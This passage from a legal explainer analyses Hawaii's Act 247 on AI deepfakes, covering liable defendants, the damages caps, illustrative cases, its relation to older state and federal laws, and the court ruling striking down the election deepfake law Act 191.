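Senators also deleted an exemption for anything else that the federal or state constitution protects. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General had argued in its *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026) that this exemption could defeat most uses of the bill's labeling rule. The conference committee later removed the labeling rule but didn't restore the exemption. Publishers can still raise the First Amendment as a defense, because no state law can override it.

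### Who is left to sue

The Act doesn't apply to a medium that merely carries other people's content. If a car dealer buys airtime for an advertisement with a fake endorsement, the person whose face appears in it can sue the dealer but not the television station. The station would be liable for a deepfake it made for its own promotion. This exemption covers "any medium" and lists newspapers and streaming services as examples, so social media companies will probably claim its protection too.

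Act 247 also does not affect Section 230, the federal law that protects online services that host other people's content. The Chamber of Progress complained in February that the bill would expose these services to suits that federal law forbids. The Hawaii Senate Committee on Labor and Technology's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3355* (2026) lists both the carrier exemption and the Section 230 clause among its amendments.

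The remaining potential defendants are the person who posted the deepfake and anyone who caused its publication, such as a business that ordered an advertisement containing it. The company whose software generated the video is usually not the publisher, because the user chose to post it. The company would be easier to sue if its own chatbot posted the video to a public feed.

Many deepfakes come from anonymous accounts, and Act 247 has no special procedure for identifying their owners. A plaintiff would normally sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the platform to hand over account records. Courts often require evidence that a claim has merit before they allow an anonymous speaker to be identified. If the records lead only to a disposable email address in another country, the plaintiff may never find anyone to pay damages.

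The plaintiff may not be able to force the platform to remove the video either. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's highest court refused to make Yelp obey a removal order from a case against one of its reviewers. A plaintiff who wins an injunction can show it to the platform and ask for removal, but the order may bind only the person who posted the video.

### What a plaintiff can recover

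A successful plaintiff can get monetary damages, reasonable attorneys' fees, court costs and a court order to remove the deepfake or stop its distribution. A plaintiff who proves malice can also get punitive damages.

Act 247 allows "up to $25,000 per advertisement or recovery of actual damages", so the $25,000 figure applies only to advertisements. Many descriptions of the damages get this wrong. The Office of the Governor of Hawaii's *Governor Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protections* (2026) gave the limit as $25,000 "per piece of content", and The Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting ‘deepfakes’* repeated the phrase. CCIA (2026) described it as $25,000 per violation.

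The drafting history suggests that the limit was deliberate. The bill's second House draft allowed up to $50,000 "per violation" in addition to actual damages. The cap was $50,000 per advertisement by the time the bill reached the Senate labor committee, according to its report. The committee halved the cap to $25,000 and made plaintiffs choose between the capped sum and their actual damages.

#### A shop owner in three advertisements

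Suppose Mele owns a surf shop in Hilo. A rival uses AI to make three different video advertisements that appear to show her recommending the rival's shop. Mele doesn't have to prove harm, because the imitation appeared in advertisements. She can seek up to $75,000 (three times $25,000) or her actual damages.

She could also sue under the Hawaii Publicity Rights Act, chapter 482P of the Hawaii Revised Statutes. It allows the larger of actual damages or $10,000 per violation, according to Chamber of Progress testimony. The table is based on the assumption that each advertisement counts as one violation.

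| Mele's provable loss | Most she could recover under Act 247 | Recovery under the Publicity Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| $50,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Act 247's $25,000 is a maximum, so a judge who thought the matter minor could award much less, while the older law's $10,000 works as a minimum. Mele should therefore sue under both laws, which Act 247 permits. A court is unlikely, however, to compensate her twice for the same loss.

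The Act does not specify how to count advertisements. It defines an advertisement as "a message published in any medium", so a single video that runs 500 times probably counts as one. It is less clear whether three slightly different edits of the same video would count as one advertisement or three.

#### A harassing video

Suppose Ana is a teacher, and her former boyfriend publicly posts a realistic AI video in which she appears to mock a disabled student. Her school suspends her without pay for two weeks before it learns the video is fake. Ana loses $2,800 in wages and spends $1,200 on counseling.

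She has a good claim because the video caused her financial loss and distress. But it isn't an advertisement, so she can't claim the capped sum. She can recover the $4,000 she lost, plus whatever a court awards for her distress and the harm to her reputation. If she proves her former boyfriend acted with malice, she can also seek punitive damages. The right to attorneys' fees may matter most, because few lawyers would take a $4,000 case without it.

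If Ana had relied on the governor's announcement, she might have expected up to $25,000 without proving any loss. The Act allows this for people whose faces appear in advertisements but not for people humiliated by a deepfake, even though its findings mention cyberbullying and nonconsensual pornography among the reasons for the law.

#### Suits by estates and the attorney general

A person's estate can sue for up to ten years after the person's death. If a singer dies in March 2027, that period ends in March 2037. The ordinary filing deadlines still apply, and Hawaii generally allows two years for defamation and personal injury suits. If the singer's estate discovered in 2035 that a 2028 advertisement had faked the singer's endorsement, it would probably be too late to sue.

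The attorney general can sue when deepfakes involve "broad public interest or widespread harm", such as a scam that uses dozens of residents' faces. The state can seek an injunction or other equitable relief in such a suit, but not damages or civil penalties like those under Act 248.

### What the Act adds to older laws

Recording Law's *Hawaii Deepfake Laws* (2026) describes the other main laws available to a victim in Hawaii.

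| Law | What it covers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity Rights Act, chapter 482P | Unauthorized commercial use of a name, voice, signature or likeness, with or without AI | The victim can sue |
| Criminal privacy law, section 711-1110.9 | Creating, disclosing or threatening to disclose a nude or sexual deepfake, with intent to cause substantial harm or for revenge | Up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
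| Federal Take It Down Act of 2025 | Knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| Act 247 | Publishing a realistic imitation in an advertisement, or one that causes harm or helps someone commit a crime | The victim can sue |

Act 247 makes the most difference in cases like Ana's. The Publicity Rights Act covers only commercial uses, while the criminal privacy law and the Take It Down Act cover only intimate images. Ana could have sued for defamation without Act 247, but she would not normally have recovered her attorneys' fees.

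Act 247 also gives victims of sexual deepfakes a statutory claim for damages, which they didn't have before in Hawaii. Unlike a prosecutor, they don't have to prove that the publisher meant to harm them. For deepfakes in advertisements, the act mainly raises the amount that people with small losses can be awarded. The Chamber of Progress wanted legislators to amend the Publicity Rights Act instead, but that wouldn't have helped Ana unless they had also extended that law beyond commercial uses.

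The older laws are more useful in some situations. A victim of a sexual deepfake should usually start with a notice under the Take It Down Act, because the platform has to act within 48 hours and the victim doesn't need to know who posted the image. If someone is threatening to release an image, the victim can go to the police under the criminal privacy law, which covers threats as well as publication. The victim can sue under Act 247 later, once they can name a defendant.

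A bill in Congress, the DEFIANCE Act, would also let victims of sexual deepfakes sue in federal court for $150,000. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by midyear.

### The ruling on Hawaii's election deepfake law

In 2024 Hawaii enacted Act 191, which made it a crime to distribute "materially deceptive media" about candidates or ballot questions during election season. The law applied only if the distributor recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The Babylon Bee, a satire website, sued along with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of Governor Green holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled".

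The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Shanlyn Park on January 30, permanently barred the state from enforcing Act 191. Park applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted political speech based on its content and treated broadcasters differently from other speakers. Park accepted that protecting elections was a compelling aim, but found that the state hadn't shown that fact-checking, public education and existing laws against defamation and election fraud would fail. The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help people recognize deepfakes, and objected only that it would take more resources than a ban.

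Park also found the law too broad and too vague. The state's lawyer conceded that it could cover a direct message that only one person saw. People had to guess whether a post created a "risk" of harm, and officials could judge this differently depending on their politics.

Hawaii chose not to appeal and agreed in May to pay more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Case closed* (2026), a release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

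The ruling came while House Bill 2137 was still in the House. The attorney general's office used the ruling to find weaknesses in the bill, and legislators fixed most of them.

| Problem in Act 191 | House Bill 2137 in mid-February | Act 247 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered private messages | Covered distribution "by any means" | Covers only publication to the public |
| Required only a risk of harm | Covered imitations "likely to cause harm" | Requires actual harm, unless the imitation is in an advertisement or helps commit a crime |
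| Made satirists add a disclaimer | Exempted parody only if labeled | Exempts parody without a label |
| Exempted broadcasters and some other companies | Exempted newspapers, television and streaming services | Exempts any medium, but only for carrying others' content |
| Covered any "digital technology" | Covered "computer-synthesized" media | Covers only AI-generated media |

These changes make Act 247 much easier to defend than Act 191. Its rule on advertisements is probably the safest part, because the First Amendment gives little protection to a false endorsement used to sell a product. The rule on harm is more open to challenge when the only harm is emotional distress. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a public figure can't recover damages for distress over a parody without proving that it contained a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew it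 was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A convincing deepfake may meet that standard, since its maker usually knows that the event never happened.

A challenger could also point out that the legislature mentioned only gaps in federal law in its findings and did not explain why existing state laws are inadequate. Park faulted the state for a similar omission when it defended Act 191.

Park's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but a Ninth Circuit decision would bind every federal trial judge in Hawaii. California's appeal of its own loss to the Babylon Bee was before the Ninth Circuit in March, when Dorney (2026) supported the website in *Brief of Professor Jordan Dorney as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees*.

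Act 247 does not replace Act 191. It exempts political expression, so a candidate targeted by a deceptive deepfake will usually have to sue for defamation instead. The legislature avoided another fight over political satire but left Hawaii without a specific rule against deceptive election deepfakes.

### The labels that legislators dropped

House Bill 2137 also contained two labeling rules until the conference committee removed them. One required a clear disclosure on realistic imitations published without the subject's consent. The other covered "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated people in advertisements who do not resemble anyone real.

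The last Senate draft had already narrowed the rule on performers. It required an advertiser to disclose a performer only if the advertiser knew that the performer falsely described a personal experience with the product or claimed a professional qualification. The draft set the fine at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The conference committee removed both labeling rules without giving a reason (Hawaii State Legislature, *Conference Committee Rep. No. 65-26*, 2026).

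An unlabeled deepfake is legal under Act 247 if it harms nobody, promotes nothing and doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The Act also doesn't cover an advertisement in which an invented AI doctor recommends a supplement, because the ad doesn't use a real person's face or voice. If the ad misleads customers, the state can still sue under its general ban on deceptive practices.
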